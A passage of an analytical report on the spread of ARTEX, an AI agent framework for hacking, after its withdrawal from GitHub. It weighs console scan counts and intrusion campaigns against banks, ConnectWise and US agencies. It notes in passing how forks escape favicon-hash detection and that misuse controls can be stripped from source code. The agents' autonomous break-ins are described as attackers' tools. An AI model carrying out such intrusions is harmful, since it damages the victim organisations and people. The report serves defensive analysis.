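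The PHP2Shell skill is the hardest case because, like the Microsoft Exchange exploit that GitHub took down in 2021, it is most useful to defenders and attackers at the same time. An agent that can carry out the attack by itself helps attackers more than defenders, since a company only needs to know that its server is vulnerable, and checking the PHP version is often enough warning to start patching.

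## Internet scans of running copies

A console appears on the internet only after someone has set up a server and started ARTEX on it, so counts of consoles are better evidence of use than forks or stars. Three security companies have counted them, with results ranging from 19 to 8,427. The companies searched in different ways and over different periods, which explains most of the gap.

### How a scan recognises a console

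Some companies scan the internet as a business. Their computers try one address after another and record the responses. If a server returns a web page, the scanner can save the page's title, its favicon and the other files it loads. Customers can then search current and old records for every server that returned a particular file.

The favicon works well for this because people who copy a program often don't replace it. The scanner converts the image into a hash, a short string that is the same for every identical copy. A researcher can install ARTEX, compute the hash of its icon and look up every address that returned the same hash. Every build of ARTEX has the same icon, according to The Hacker News, so a search by icon also finds renamed copies that a search for the name "ARTEX" would miss.

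If a fork's maker changes even one pixel of the icon, the hash changes and the fork is no longer counted. A console behind a firewall doesn't appear either, and a careful operator would put it there. The search can also match things that aren't working copies of ARTEX, such as a researcher's decoy that uses the real icon.

Scans can also miss consoles because they don't check every port. Ports are the numbered channels on which programs listen for connections, and a server has more than 65,000, far too many for a scanner to try at every address every day. About three-quarters of the exposed consoles found were on ARTEX's default port, 8787, so a search of that port alone would have missed the rest. There may be more on ports that scanners rarely check.

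Most of these errors make the counts too low, and they don't affect all operators equally. ARTEX shipped with its console open to the internet, so the counts over-represent operators who kept the default settings. A state-aligned group that hides its consoles might not appear in the counts.

### Intezer's running total

The largest count comes from Intezer, a security company, which searched by icon through internet crawl records from the company Validin. The search covered the period from 1 June, about eight weeks before ARTEX's release, to 24 November. Intezer found 8,427 consoles, of which 7,596 first appeared after the withdrawal. Between 900 and 1,300 new consoles appeared each week after the withdrawal, compared with fewer than 10 a week in August. About 4,200 were online in the last week of the study.

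In this count a console is an IP address, the number that identifies a machine on the internet. An operator who moves ARTEX to a new server therefore counts twice. Several people can also share one console, and they can't be told apart in the count.

"First appeared" also means that the crawler first saw the console on that date. Someone may have installed it days earlier, and the crawler could have missed a console that ran only briefly between two visits. If Validin had started visiting port 8787 more often in October, its count of new consoles would have risen even without any new installations. There is no sign that this happened, and other companies' scans confirm well over a thousand consoles by November. But the rise is steep enough that it is worth checking how often the crawler visited.

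The median console stayed reachable for 8 days, and 1,458 consoles stayed reachable for 30 days or more. The median probably understates how long ARTEX installations lasted, because the data stop on 24 November. A console that first appeared on 20 November has a recorded life of a few days at most, even if it is still running.

The same cut-off affects the 30-day figure, because only consoles that appeared by about 25 October had time to last 30 days. At the weekly rates Intezer found, roughly 3,000 to 4,000 consoles had appeared by then, so the 1,458 that lasted that long are between a third and a half of them. Many operators evidently kept ARTEX running for a month or more, longer than they would need just to try it out.

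A console that disappears from scans may still be in use, because its operator may have moved it or put it behind a firewall. The operator may also have shut it down, or the hosting company may have suspended the server.

Intezer has a commercial interest in how people read these results. The Hacker News article argues that defences built around one named tool go out of date, a conclusion that suits a seller of broader products. The article has no named reporter, and its link to Intezer contains a tag of the kind marketers use to track visitors from a campaign. It is unclear whether Intezer paid for the article. Either way, the counts are more trustworthy than the framing, because anyone with access to Validin's records can repeat the search. Repeating it would not confirm the claim that the withdrawal backfired, which is an interpretation.

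### Censys's snapshot

Censys counted 1,465 internet-connected machines with exposed consoles on 3 and 4 November, according to *Artex AI attack consoles*, a post by Alum (2026) for the security company Suriq. Censys looked for the console's page title together with files from Next.js, the software its web pages use, instead of looking for the icon.

About 650 of those hosts were in two blocks of identically configured servers. The larger block had 493 consoles on addresses owned by the hosting company PEG Tech, all with the same ports open. The other had 157 on Yancy Limited's addresses, built from a shared template. Censys infers that someone was buying servers in bulk and installing ARTEX on them automatically. It doesn't say that the hosting companies ran the consoles themselves.

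Without those two blocks, roughly 815 distinct-looking deployments remain, Poireault reported. That isn't a count of operators either, because one person can run several servers that look different, and two people who follow the same instructions can end up with servers that look alike. But the blocks do show that consoles can far outnumber the people running them. About 44% of the consoles in the snapshot may have belonged to a handful of customers, perhaps only one or two.

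Alum also gives three results from Hunt.io, another company that scans the internet. A search by page title found about 1,300 consoles, and a search by Hunt.io's own malware label found 1,303. A third search looked for "ARTEX" as the issuer of a server's security certificate, which lets a browser make an encrypted connection. It found only 19, evidently because few ARTEX servers presented a certificate with that name, so this search alone would have greatly understated ARTEX's use.

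The title searches by Censys and Hunt.io agree fairly well, which is reassuring, but both will miss many of the same consoles because they looked for the same title. Censys found renamed versions, including one called "ARTEX MX", and said the worldwide total was "likely higher", as TechRadar reported.

### What "exposed" means, and who the operators are

Some coverage makes these consoles sound more open than the evidence supports. Сизов, following a report by the technology news site TechCrunch, writes that more than 800 deployments were accessible without a password. Alum disputes this, saying that Censys reported only that the consoles were reachable from the internet, which ARTEX doesn't require, and described no way around the login. Strangers could probably log in to some of them, because many operators never change the default login details, but no published count covers those cases.

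TechRadar's article opens with "around 1,500 malicious instances" but later reports Censys's statement that not all of them are malicious. The later statement is better supported. According to Сизов, Silas Cutler, who wrote the Censys report, said that authorised testers use many of the installations. The Hacker News also attributes many of the consoles Intezer found to researchers and red teams (testers who imitate attackers).

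Censys found that 155 of the hosts, or 10.6%, also ran at least one other program that it classes as a threat. Some of those programs, such as Vshell and Cobalt Strike, let an operator control machines after a break-in. Censys also found 43 hosts running software for sharing or reselling access to language models, some of which may be among the 155.

The 155 hosts can't be used to estimate the number of criminals. Red teams also use Cobalt Strike, and Censys's list of threats includes ScopeSentry, the scanning platform by ARTEX's developer, Autumn-27. The count would include a tester who installed both ARTEX and ScopeSentry, but miss an attacker who kept ARTEX on a separate server.

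The share of exposed consoles that attackers run is therefore unknown, which limits how well any of the counts can measure harm. If testers set up most of the new consoles, a rise from 150 to 1,100 a week might have led to few additional attacks. A small number of skilled attackers could also do a lot of damage without adding much to the total.

### Fitting the counts together

Censys found 1,465 consoles over two days, while Intezer counted 8,427 addresses where a console had appeared at any time in almost six months. Many consoles last only a week or so, so a large share of those in any cumulative count are already offline.

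Intezer's figure of 4,200 for the final week is the better one to compare with Censys's, but it is still nearly three times as large. Growth could explain most of the difference. Intezer's total after the withdrawal averages about 1,130 new consoles a week, and at that rate around 3,200 would have appeared between 5 and 24 November. The other 1,000 or so would have to predate Censys's snapshot, and Censys found more than that.

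Intezer's method would probably have found somewhat more than 1,465 consoles on 4 November. About 160 new ones were appearing each day. If half of them lasted at least 8 days, some 650 from the previous 8 days were still up. Most of the 1,458 long-lived consoles were probably up too, bringing the total to as many as 2,100 before adding those that lasted between 8 and 30 days. Some gap is expected because Censys searched partly by page title, and a renamed fork can change its title but keep the icon.

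These rough calculations assume that new consoles arrived at a steady rate, but they are enough to show that the two companies don't contradict each other. A reasonable estimate is that 1,500 to 2,500 consoles were running at any one time in early November, and perhaps 3,000 or more by the 24th, not counting those that scans can't detect.

### The Swiss statement

Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) also reported, in *Cyberattacks involving AI agents*, published on 24 November, that the number of AI agents accessible via the internet, such as ARTEX or CyberStrikeAI, had almost doubled since October.

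The statement covers several tools and gives no total for any of them. It doesn't name a data source or counting method. The NCSC presumably means consoles or servers when it writes "AI agents", because one ARTEX console runs several agents. "Since October" could mean since the beginning or the end of the month.

That makes a large difference for ARTEX. Intezer's running total grew about tenfold between 8 October and 24 November, from 831 to 8,427. At an even pace, it would have reached about 4,500 by the end of October and then nearly doubled by 24 November. The Swiss statement could therefore agree with Intezer's data if it starts from the end of October, or from an earlier date if the other tools in the count grew much more slowly than ARTEX.

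The NCSC's figure supports the general direction, but it may come from one of the same scanning companies, in which case it adds no independent evidence. It is also of little use as evidence about the withdrawal, because a doubling across several tools from an unknown starting date can't show whether anything changed on 8 October.

### Growth before the withdrawal

According to Intezer's figures, 7,596 of the 8,427 consoles appeared after Autumn-27 withdrew the code, so 831 appeared before. Fewer than 10 a week appeared in August, so nearly all of the 831 must have appeared between 1 September and 8 October.

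| Period in 2026 | Days | New consoles | Average per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 July to 31 August | 37 | about 50 at most | under 10 |
| 1 September to 8 October | 38 | about 780 to 830 | about 145 to 155 |
| 9 October to 24 November | 47 | 7,596 | about 1,130 |

*Calculated from Intezer's totals, assuming that the August rate also held in the last days of July.*

New consoles appeared at least 14 times as fast in September and early October as in August. After the withdrawal, the rate rose again by a factor of about seven or eight. The first increase was proportionally larger and came while the original repository was still online and before CrowdStrike had published anything, so the withdrawal did not start the growth.

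The average of about 150 a week does not show whether growth was steady or accelerating. If 9 new consoles had appeared in the last week of August and the number of new consoles had then doubled every week, there would have been about 800 consoles by 8 October, which fits Intezer's total. New consoles would have been appearing at a rate of nearly 600 a week when the repository went offline. One more doubling would have brought the rate to about 1,150 a week, well within the range that Intezer found afterwards.

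Growth on that path did not speed up in October. The doubling continued for about another week and then stopped, because the rate never went above 1,300. Someone who saw only this curve might conclude that the withdrawal had worked, since growth levelled off shortly after it.

If new consoles had instead appeared at a steady 150 a week from the start of September, the total would also be about 800. But the rate would then have jumped sevenfold around the time of the withdrawal, which looks much more like a backfire. The totals fit both paths. Validin's records contain the dates of new consoles, and a chart of these for each week of September would do much to show which path is closer to the truth.

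Even the doubling path wouldn't prove that the withdrawal slowed ARTEX's spread. New programs often spread quickly at first and then more slowly as fewer interested people are left to adopt them. Another six weeks of doubling would have produced tens of thousands of consoles, and growth would have levelled off at some point even if the original repository had stayed up.

### Publicity and the English translation

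CrowdStrike's report on 7 October is the most obvious alternative explanation, because it gave both attackers and defenders a reason to try ARTEX. The withdrawal and the English translation both came a day later, so weekly figures can't separate their effects from the report's.

If no week after the withdrawal brought more than 1,300 new consoles, the first two weeks must have brought at least about 1,470 for the total to reach 7,596. That is an average of more than 700 a week by 22 October. Publicity from Microsoft's report on the ConnectWise compromise can't explain most of this early increase, because the report only came out on 21 October.

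The November warnings came later still, with Censys publishing its report on 5 November and the FBI following on the 13th. On 18 November, Sabin (2026) wrote in *The terrifying rise of AI hacking tools*, for the news site Axios, that widely available AI tools were helping hackers breach corporate networks within hours. Cox reported on the people redistributing ARTEX on the 23rd, a day before Intezer's data end. New consoles stayed within the same range of 900 to 1,300 a week throughout this time.

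The scans show no late surge to match the one on GitHub, where forks of the translation were growing very quickly on 20 November. Perhaps many of the people who forked the project that week never ran it, or hadn't yet done so by the 24th. Some operators may also have learned from the press coverage to hide their consoles, in which case installations could have increased without the scans detecting it.

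The translation seems to explain only a limited part of the increase in October. Of the consoles with a readable title, 19% had an English interface and about 1% had a Korean one. If the same split holds for all 8,427 consoles, about 1,600 had an English interface. Even if all of these appeared after the withdrawal and ran the translation, they would amount to about 240 a week, roughly a quarter of the increase over the September average.

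Most of the new operators must then have used a build with a Chinese interface. Some could have got it from the translation's repository if that also offered a Chinese version, but most of them probably used clones, forks of the original or other re-uploads. The translation attracted the most attention on GitHub, but it may not have been the main source of running copies. In that case, removing only the translation would have left the main sources available.

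The language split also slightly weakens the idea that English-language news drove the increase. The evidence is weak because someone who reads English news can run a Chinese build, and news about a Chinese-made tool presumably reached Chinese-speaking readers too.

### Consoles that were not new users

A console counted as new after 8 October may belong to someone who already had ARTEX. If the operators of all 831 earlier consoles had moved to a new address every 8 days, they would have produced about 4,900 "new" consoles by 24 November, nearly two-thirds of the 7,596, without any additional users. This is an extreme case, because many consoles stayed at one address for a month and some of the 831 had probably gone offline before the withdrawal. But attackers had more reason to move after October, when security companies began publishing the addresses they had found.

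This problem has less effect on the number of consoles online, because an operator who moves normally leaves the old address empty. At most 831 of the consoles in Intezer's data could have been online on 8 October, compared with about 4,200 in the final week. Even if every operator had moved once during that week and been counted twice, there would still have been about 2,100 consoles, roughly two and a half times the earlier maximum, so moves alone can't explain the growth.

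Bulk installation can also raise the count without many new users. If all 650 consoles in Censys's two blocks appeared after the withdrawal, they would make up about 9% of the consoles that appeared in that period. Removing them would lower the weekly average from about 1,130 to about 1,030. The effect could be larger if the same customers kept replacing their servers or if Censys missed other blocks, but the known blocks are too small to explain the rise.

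The number of copies run by researchers is harder to estimate. Joensen describes how Baldur Security set up ARTEX with the Chinese language model GLM-5.3 and pointed it at the company's own domain. Many other security teams had a reason to run similar tests after 7 October, including companies that wanted to know whether their defences would detect an attack. The short median life could reflect teams that shut down their servers after a few days of testing, but it could also reflect attackers who change servers often.

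However, only a great many researchers could account for most of the consoles. If, to use invented numbers, 500 research teams each left two consoles exposed, those consoles would make up 13% of the 7,596. Working penetration testers and curious amateurs are a more likely source, since they outnumber researchers and may be less careful about settings. Their consoles count as real adoption of ARTEX, even if these users never attack anyone without permission.

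### Whether the removal backfired

The scans show that ARTEX kept spreading after its code was withdrawn from GitHub, at least among operators whose consoles are visible. Both the number of new consoles and the number online were several times higher in November than before the withdrawal. People must still have been able to get copies, unless a few hundred early users set up almost all the later consoles.

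The claim that removal backfired means that more people ran ARTEX than would have if Autumn-27 had left the repository up. Testing this requires knowing how many new consoles would have appeared each week after 8 October if the original had still been available while CrowdStrike's report was in the news. If that number was 2,000, the withdrawal prevented about 870 new consoles a week, and if it was 700, the withdrawal added about 430. Intezer's data are compatible with either, and also with no effect.

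Removing ARTEX could plausibly have either helped or slowed its spread. A withdrawal prompts people to save copies and suggests that the program is effective, since few developers withdraw a tool because it doesn't work. Some newcomers must have given up when they found the original gone, but this obstacle was probably small because a translation was on the same site from the first day.

Publicity seems a more likely cause of any jump in October than the withdrawal, because people have more reason to want a tool after hearing that it worked against banks than after hearing that its author withdrew it. But this is a judgement about motives, which the scans don't record. The two causes also overlap, because later coverage of ARTEX included the withdrawal.

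It would help to know whether most of the consoles that appeared in October ran the last version that Autumn-27 published or versions that other people had modified since. Modified versions would mean that ARTEX was already spreading through forks rather than copies of the original. A scanner might be able to tell the versions apart by the files that a console loads, just as it recognises the icon.

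### Other frameworks as a comparison

General demand for agentic offensive frameworks was probably rising in the autumn of 2026, regardless of what happened to ARTEX. Counts of other frameworks give a rough check on how much this demand contributed to ARTEX's spread. Intezer used the same icon method to count consoles of PentAGI, CyberStrikeAI, Cairn and HexStrike AI over the same months. ARTEX had far more consoles than any of them, although it is the newest.

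The totals for PentAGI and Cairn are too low because both were online before June, and the totals exclude any console that had disappeared by then. Some frameworks may also be less likely than ARTEX to leave a console open to the internet by default, so the ranking is better evidence of how many consoles are exposed than of how many people use each framework.

Still, general demand alone does not easily explain the newest tool's wide lead. Something specific to ARTEX must have attracted operators or made their consoles unusually visible. Possible causes include the program's quality, its developer's existing following from ScopeSentry, the publicity, the bulk installations, and the withdrawal itself.

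Totals for the whole period don't show when the other frameworks grew, so a week-by-week comparison would be much more useful. If the number of new CyberStrikeAI consoles also rose sharply in the second week of October, general demand for this class of tools would become a more likely explanation for the rise in ARTEX. If that number stayed flat, the cause would more likely be specific to ARTEX.

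Such a comparison would have to allow for people switching tools. Someone who looked for ARTEX, found the repository gone and installed CyberStrikeAI instead would raise the count for CyberStrikeAI, making an effect of the withdrawal look like general demand. Censys also found CyberStrikeAI on 70 of its 1,465 ARTEX hosts, and Cutler suggested that operators were running several frameworks side by side. Even if the counts for the other tools stayed flat, CrowdStrike's report and the withdrawal would remain competing explanations, since both concerned ARTEX and came a day apart.

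## Attacks reported before and after the removal

The spread of ARTEX matters most if it led to more break-ins. Intrusion reports are the most direct evidence of whether it did, but companies often publish them weeks later, so the table lists the main campaigns by when the attacks happened.

| Campaign | When the attackers struck | Targets | Who the attackers were |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korean finance | Late September to early October | Banks and other financial companies | Unnamed, probably a Chinese speaker after money (moderate confidence) |
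| Storm-0940 | From September; ConnectWise on 15 October | Hundreds of organisations worldwide | A group aligned with the Chinese state, according to Microsoft |
| Crafty Falcon | By 9 October, and again before 4 November | Indian lenders, payment companies and cryptocurrency exchanges | A previously unknown group |
| ARTEX-Harvester | Late October to mid-November | More than a dozen organisations | One unnamed operator, tied to the victims with varying confidence |
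| US agencies | Unclear; in the news from 24 November | An intelligence analysis system and an FBI database | Hackers affiliated with China, according to US officials |

### Attackers who already had ARTEX

The attacker in the South Korean campaign stole data from several financial companies. *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (Coker, 2026) reports that 25,000 people were affected at Shinhan Bank and 40,000 at Yegaram Savings Bank. The FBI puts the campaign's total at about 67,000. Korean regulators confirmed hacking incidents at 16 financial companies, affecting roughly 100,000 people, according to *AI gave the hacker the tools, weak security opened the door* (Moon, 2026). Some of those incidents may have been unrelated to ARTEX.

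The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026) reported that CrowdStrike had moderate confidence that the attacker spoke Chinese, because the prompts were in Chinese and the attacker used ARTEX, a Chinese-made tool. The choice of tool was a reasonable clue in early October, but it is a much weaker one now that thousands of people have forked an English translation.

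Neither Coker nor The Korea Times mentions which version of ARTEX the attacker ran. The version matters little here because the attacker's server was in use by mid-August, when the original repository was still online.

Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike told Moon that AI had done "all of it" for a relatively unskilled attacker, including work that used to require a specialist. But he also blamed the victims' poor security. The attacker got into several companies through supporting systems for employees or loan brokers, which had been tested less than the core banking systems. A copy of ARTEX does less damage where such systems are well secured.

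Storm-0940 had been using ARTEX since September and attacked ConnectWise a week after the tool's removal from GitHub. Kapko (2026), in *Microsoft pins ConnectWise supply-chain attack to China-state aligned threat group*, reports that in the four days to 14 October the group tried and failed to guess the passwords of 327 accounts at eight organisations. The next day it attacked ConnectWise's Cloud Backup service, which has access to customers' Microsoft 365 accounts, and used that access to get into some of them. ConnectWise shut down services on 17 October.

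Anyone counting attacks by date would put ConnectWise in the "after" column, yet no removal on 8 October could have prevented it.

Greig (2026) reports in *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents* that Microsoft linked the attack to Storm-0940 by matching internet addresses from its own investigations with addresses that ConnectWise had published. Neither Greig nor Kapko gives a confidence level for this attribution or specifies the version of ARTEX.

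The number of victims is easy to overstate because sources differ on what happened to the 2,250 tenants they cite. The FBI's notice of 13 November, as summarised in gHale's *ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework Advisory* (2026), refers to a compromise that "enabled access" to more than 2,250 tenants (separate organisations' areas within Microsoft 365). Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack* describes the same 2,250 as tenants where the agents attempted to sign in. Kapko noted that Microsoft didn't say how many customers the group had compromised. Microsoft cautioned that a successful login need not mean stolen data, and said that most of the group's targeting failed, although the group gained lasting, privileged access at "many organizations".

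The FBI's notice cites these two campaigns as its notable examples and lists victims in ten sectors, from manufacturing to law. Its three-hour figure for the fastest intrusions probably comes from the Storm-0940 case, because Microsoft had reported the same figure three weeks earlier. The notice also warns about forks, but the attackers in both campaigns had ARTEX before the developer withdrew it.

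ARTEX had spread well beyond these two attackers by late October. Greig mentions attacks on Japanese financial institutions and a 21 October report in which the security company Zscaler described targets in dozens of industries across several countries. Microsoft said the same day that attackers from various regions were using ARTEX. Early users probably account for much of this activity, since the reports came less than two weeks after the withdrawal.

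### Campaigns that continued or began later

India's national computer emergency team, CERT-In, gives the name Crafty Falcon to a group that makes unauthorised transfers from financial companies and steals from cryptocurrency wallets. The group's attacks continued after ARTEX was withdrawn from GitHub, but they almost certainly began earlier, since Deccan Chronicle's *Cert-In* (2026) dates the agency's first warning about the campaign to 9 October, one day after the withdrawal.

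On 4 November CERT-In issued a second warning, which named ARTEX. *India Warns of New AI-Driven Cyber-Attacks Targeting Financial Sector* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the group had returned to companies that received the first warning but had not fully fixed their systems. According to *CERT-In warns financial firms as AI-driven 'Crafty Falcon' cyberattacks escalate* (Prokerala, 2026), CERT-In saw a "significant escalation" and was still receiving reports of successful intrusions.

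It is unclear whether Crafty Falcon had ARTEX from the start. The October warning concerned the misuse of payment systems, so the group could have added ARTEX later, from a fork or a re-upload. But investigators also found two other agentic frameworks, CyberStrikeAI and Cairn, at the affected companies, sometimes alongside ARTEX, so the group would probably have continued its attacks without ARTEX.

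Poireault notes that most earlier campaigns using these tools had links to China. This is weak evidence about who Crafty Falcon is, since anyone can download the tools.

The ARTEX-Harvester campaign is a better candidate for harm that followed the withdrawal. McCarthy and Ramati of Wiz, who are tracking it along with about a dozen other campaigns, tied it to activity at more than a dozen organisations between late October and mid-November. The operator tried many ways into many organisations at once, mostly without success. In the one successful attack that McCarthy and Ramati describe in detail, the operator used stolen credentials to enter private code repositories, moved from there into the victim's cloud systems and took more credentials.

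McCarthy and Ramati grouped these attacks by shared technical traits and didn't name a person or country behind them. They also warned against attributing all ARTEX activity to one attacker, because many unrelated operators use ARTEX.

India's CERT-In warned about agentic offensive frameworks in general in a 20 November entry in its *Advisories*. It reported finding them in attacks on businesses, government bodies, universities and research institutions. CERT-In searched for this activity rather than waiting for victims to report it. The warning is useful evidence that the attacks affected many kinds of organisations, but it doesn't show that they had become more common since October.

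### The breaches at US agencies

The best-known case is among the least certain. The Straits Times' *US spy agencies suffer breach of some unclassified information* (2026), a New York Times story from 24 November, reported that the CIA and at least two other spy agencies had recently discovered a breach of a system for analysing public information. It said the attackers may have used ARTEX and that investigators suspected China. ThreatRoundup's *Hackers Hit the CIA's Unclassified Open-Source Intel System* (2026) said that a day later neither the CIA nor the Office of the Director of National Intelligence had confirmed ARTEX's use or China's involvement, and nobody had published technical details that outsiders could check.

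By 4 December officials had become "quite confident" that hackers affiliated with China broke into the intelligence system, according to Inquisitr's *China-linked hackers likely used AI tool Artex to breach CIA and FBI* (2026), which relays another New York Times report. Officials and outside experts also thought ARTEX had likely played a part in a breach of the FBI's National Crime Information Center, a database that police forces across the country use.

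The officials were confident about who attacked the intelligence system, but the hackers' use of Artex on the FBI's database was only "likely." Constantin's (2026) headline, *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems*, combines the two claims and omits "likely."

The break-in may have happened long before it was discovered. If the attackers got into the intelligence system in September, the case belongs with the Storm-0940 and South Korean bank attacks. If they got in during November, they could still have been using a clone from August.

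### Whether the later attackers used redistributed copies

None of these accounts ties a particular intrusion to a particular fork or re-upload. McCarthy and Ramati come closest, writing that the activity they have observed since late September involves ARTEX, "its public forks and rebrands", and similar tools. So attackers do use modified copies, according to Wiz. But the two months of activity it describes include time before and after the withdrawal, and McCarthy and Ramati don't say which version was behind ARTEX-Harvester. Its operator could have cloned the original in September and gone unnoticed by Wiz until late October.

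Redistributed copies probably still played some part. About nine in ten of the exposed consoles that Intezer counted appeared after the withdrawal. Some of their operators must be attackers, and newcomers among them could no longer use the original repository. This inference rests on the number of consoles, which does not show how many victims there were.

Investigators could sometimes identify which version of ARTEX an attacker used. An attacker's server may hold the program's files, and a fork often differs recognisably from the original. For example, the maintained successor gained its PHP2Shell skill on 21 October, so an attacker whose copy has that skill probably got it from the successor or something derived from it. CrowdStrike recovered ARTEX configuration files from the South Korean attacker's servers, so such evidence can survive. Publishing the version along with the other technical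 details would take little extra work.

### Wiz's report of a surge

McCarthy and Ramati also made the strongest claim that harm increased. On 23 November, they wrote of "explosive growth in successful agentic attacks" over the previous three weeks. As evidence, they said that vendors had disclosed twenty more related incidents since the end of October, when a Wiz post had linked nine, and that requests to Wiz's incident response team for help had tripled.

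If the nine incidents all became public in October, disclosures rose from about two a week to nearly seven. However, disclosures can come well after attacks. A company that spent two weeks investigating an October break-in would add to the November figure. Companies may also have become more willing to mention AI agents once the subject was in the news.

The tripling of requests is harder to explain as a delay, because companies usually ask for help when they find a problem. The increase also fits reports from other incident responders who couldn't keep up with demand. But the claim doesn't include a starting number, and some of the new requests may have come from worried companies that had no intruder. Wiz also sells protection against these attacks, which is another reason to want the underlying numbers.

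Both figures cover all agentic attacks. McCarthy and Ramati mention Cairn, CyberStrikeAI, HexStrike and attackers' private tools alongside ARTEX, so ARTEX's share of the increase is unknown. PHP2Shell may also have contributed to the increase, since attackers could exploit it from late October with or without ARTEX.

The surge probably reflects a real increase in attacks, but it is weaker evidence that redistributing ARTEX caused the increase. According to Kapko, Igor Tsyganskiy, an executive vice president at Microsoft, wrote on 21 October that a wave of AI-driven attacks had been under way since early October. If so, attacks were rising before most of the redistributed copies existed.

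### Cheap and unreliable agents

Check Point's researchers found that a campaign with ARTEX costs its operator a few hundred dollars. The program itself is free, so nearly all attackers could afford to try it and to fail often. If an attacker spent $300 on a campaign against 100 organisations and got into only one (these numbers are invented), the break-in would have cost $300 despite a 99% failure rate.

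The agents often fail, and the figures from Storm-0940's password guessing are consistent with such a tool. The group made more than 111,000 failed attempts on 11 October alone. According to Greig, nearly 98% of the campaign's activity returned a response that the account was locked. These totals show how fast the agents work, but they are a poor measure of how many people were harmed.

The false successes that Check Point found also make victims harder to count. Some of the best evidence on ARTEX comes from the agents' records on attackers' own servers. If an agent recorded that it had stolen a database when it hadn't, an investigator who relied on that record would count one victim too many. The South Korean figures are more reliable in this respect because the banks reported breaches themselves.

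### What case reports miss

An intrusion appears in public reports only if somebody notices it, recognises the tool and decides to publish. Each step makes some attackers' intrusions more likely to be reported than others'.

ARTEX is fairly easy to notice in its usual form. Huntress' *ARTEX Intrusions* describes more than 270 commands in an hour, and McCarthy and Ramati found that the agents often labelled their own work as penetration testing. An operator using a modified copy without those labels may look like any other intruder, so case reports could miss the attacks that would best show whether forks contributed to the harm.

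Careless attackers are also over-represented among reported attacks, because more careful groups are unlikely to leave investigators as much information. CrowdStrike learned much about the South Korean attacker because the person left folders open to the internet and, as The Korea Times reported, had asked Claude to write a CV using personal details.

ARTEX attacks also suddenly became easier to recognize on 7 October, when CrowdStrike published its report. Before then, few investigators had reason to look for ARTEX, and they could easily have recorded an August or September intrusion as an ordinary break-in. Afterwards, security companies published signs to look for, so the number of identified cases would have risen even if attackers had used ARTEX at a constant rate.

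Vendors mainly see attacks on their own customers. Microsoft is well placed to see attacks on Microsoft 365, and Wiz sees attacks on cloud systems, but a small company that buys from neither may never learn what attacked it. Vendors also choose which cases to publish, and a dramatic attack makes better publicity than a failed one. Several reports repeat the same cases. Arete's *Threat Actor Leverages AI to Breach FortiGate Devices* cites the ConnectWise and South Korean attacks as its significant examples, as the FBI does, but calls the South Korean attacker Storm-3358. A reader who didn't realize that both names refer to the same attacker could count that campaign twice.

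The console counts can't fill these gaps, because many of the consoles belong to researchers and authorised testers. Dividing known attacks by known consoles would therefore give a meaningless rate.

The delay in reporting attacks is another difficulty. Investigators took seven weeks in the South Korean case. With the same delay, a break-in by somebody who forked the English translation on 20 November would not become public until January 2027.

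## What happened when other attack tools were removed

The closest comparison to ARTEX is CyberStrikeAI, another agentic offensive framework. Its owner removed it from GitHub on 26 November 2026, seven weeks after ARTEX disappeared, so there is little evidence yet of the effect. Older campaigns against the commercial tool Cobalt Strike and websites that sell attacks have longer records, but they worked differently and had far more resources.

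### CyberStrikeAI

A developer known as Ed1s0nZ put the first CyberStrikeAI code on GitHub on 8 November 2025, according to *Tracking CyberStrikeAI Usage* by Team Cymru, a security company that monitors internet traffic. Few people seem to have run it at first. Team Cymru found 21 servers running it between 20 January and 26 February 2026. One of them belonged to an attacker whom Amazon's researchers had already written about.

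Researchers had documented misuse of CyberStrikeAI months before ThreatBook, a Chinese security company, bought it in late September. *ThreatBook acquires CyberStrikeAI in red team push* (Veloso, 2026) reported on 2 October that the company would keep the open-source version available and add controls to reduce misuse, but ThreatBook discontinued that version eight weeks later.

The planned controls probably wouldn't have stopped many attackers. Anyone who has a program's source code can remove its checks, and people who already had a copy didn't need to install the new version.

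ThreatBook said in its announcement that it was removing the tool because attackers were increasingly using AI penetration testing tools, including CyberStrikeAI. It called the removal permanent and offered a closed-source edition only to verified companies. The decision also rids ThreatBook of a free competitor to its paid product, but the stated reason is credible because security companies had been reporting attacks with CyberStrikeAI. In November, Kaspersky described one such campaign against educational organisations in Africa and Latin America.

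CyberStrikeAI had more than 1,300 forks and 7,400 stars before its removal, according to The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026). Those numbers come from an archived copy of the GitHub page dated 10 October, more than six weeks before the removal, so the final totals were probably higher. Independent forks were still accessible on 30 November.

CyberStrikeAI had about 18 forks for every 100 stars, while the English translation of ARTEX had about 37. People who knew that the original ARTEX was gone may have been more eager to keep their own copy. Automated accounts could also explain the difference.

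ThreatBook told users to question the safety of forks. It sells the official version, so it has an interest in saying this, but at least one copy of ARTEX did contain a backdoor, according to YAC News' *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (2026).

CyberStrikeAI's withdrawal could eventually provide a better test of the effect of removal than ARTEX's. ARTEX was withdrawn one day after the first public report of its misuse, whereas the misuse of CyberStrikeAI had been public for most of a year. Intezer counted CyberStrikeAI consoles until 24 November, two days before the withdrawal, so repeating the search in January would allow a comparison of the numbers before and after. The comparison would need careful interpretation, since news of the withdrawal and the already high interest in this class of tools could also affect the count.

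### Shai-Hulud

On 12 May 2026, somebody posted the source code of Shai-Hulud on GitHub. Shai-Hulud is a framework for stealing passwords and spreading malicious code through software packages. Datadog Security Labs' *Shai-Hulud Goes Open Source* (2026) attributes it to TeamPCP, a group behind a series of such attacks that spring. A note with the code invited others to adapt it.

The repository was gone by the time Datadog published its analysis the next day. Datadog writes that GitHub "appears" to have removed it after people had made multiple forks. This is Datadog's inference, not a statement from GitHub. The code appeared under several accounts that attackers had probably taken over, so the real owners could instead have deleted it when they noticed.

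Removal by GitHub is still the more likely explanation, because Shai-Hulud falls under the site's ban on code that directly supports attacks much more clearly than ARTEX does. Its developers released it as a weapon and did not claim it was for testing. GitHub would have had little reason to fear a repeat of the 2021 dispute over the Exchange exploit, because defenders had wanted access to that exploit too.

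If GitHub did remove the code, the takedown had about as good a chance of working as one could expect, because the code's purpose was plain and it was online for a day at most, compared with 74 days for ARTEX. People still copied it in that time, including researchers at Datadog, and an attacker watching for the release could have done the same.

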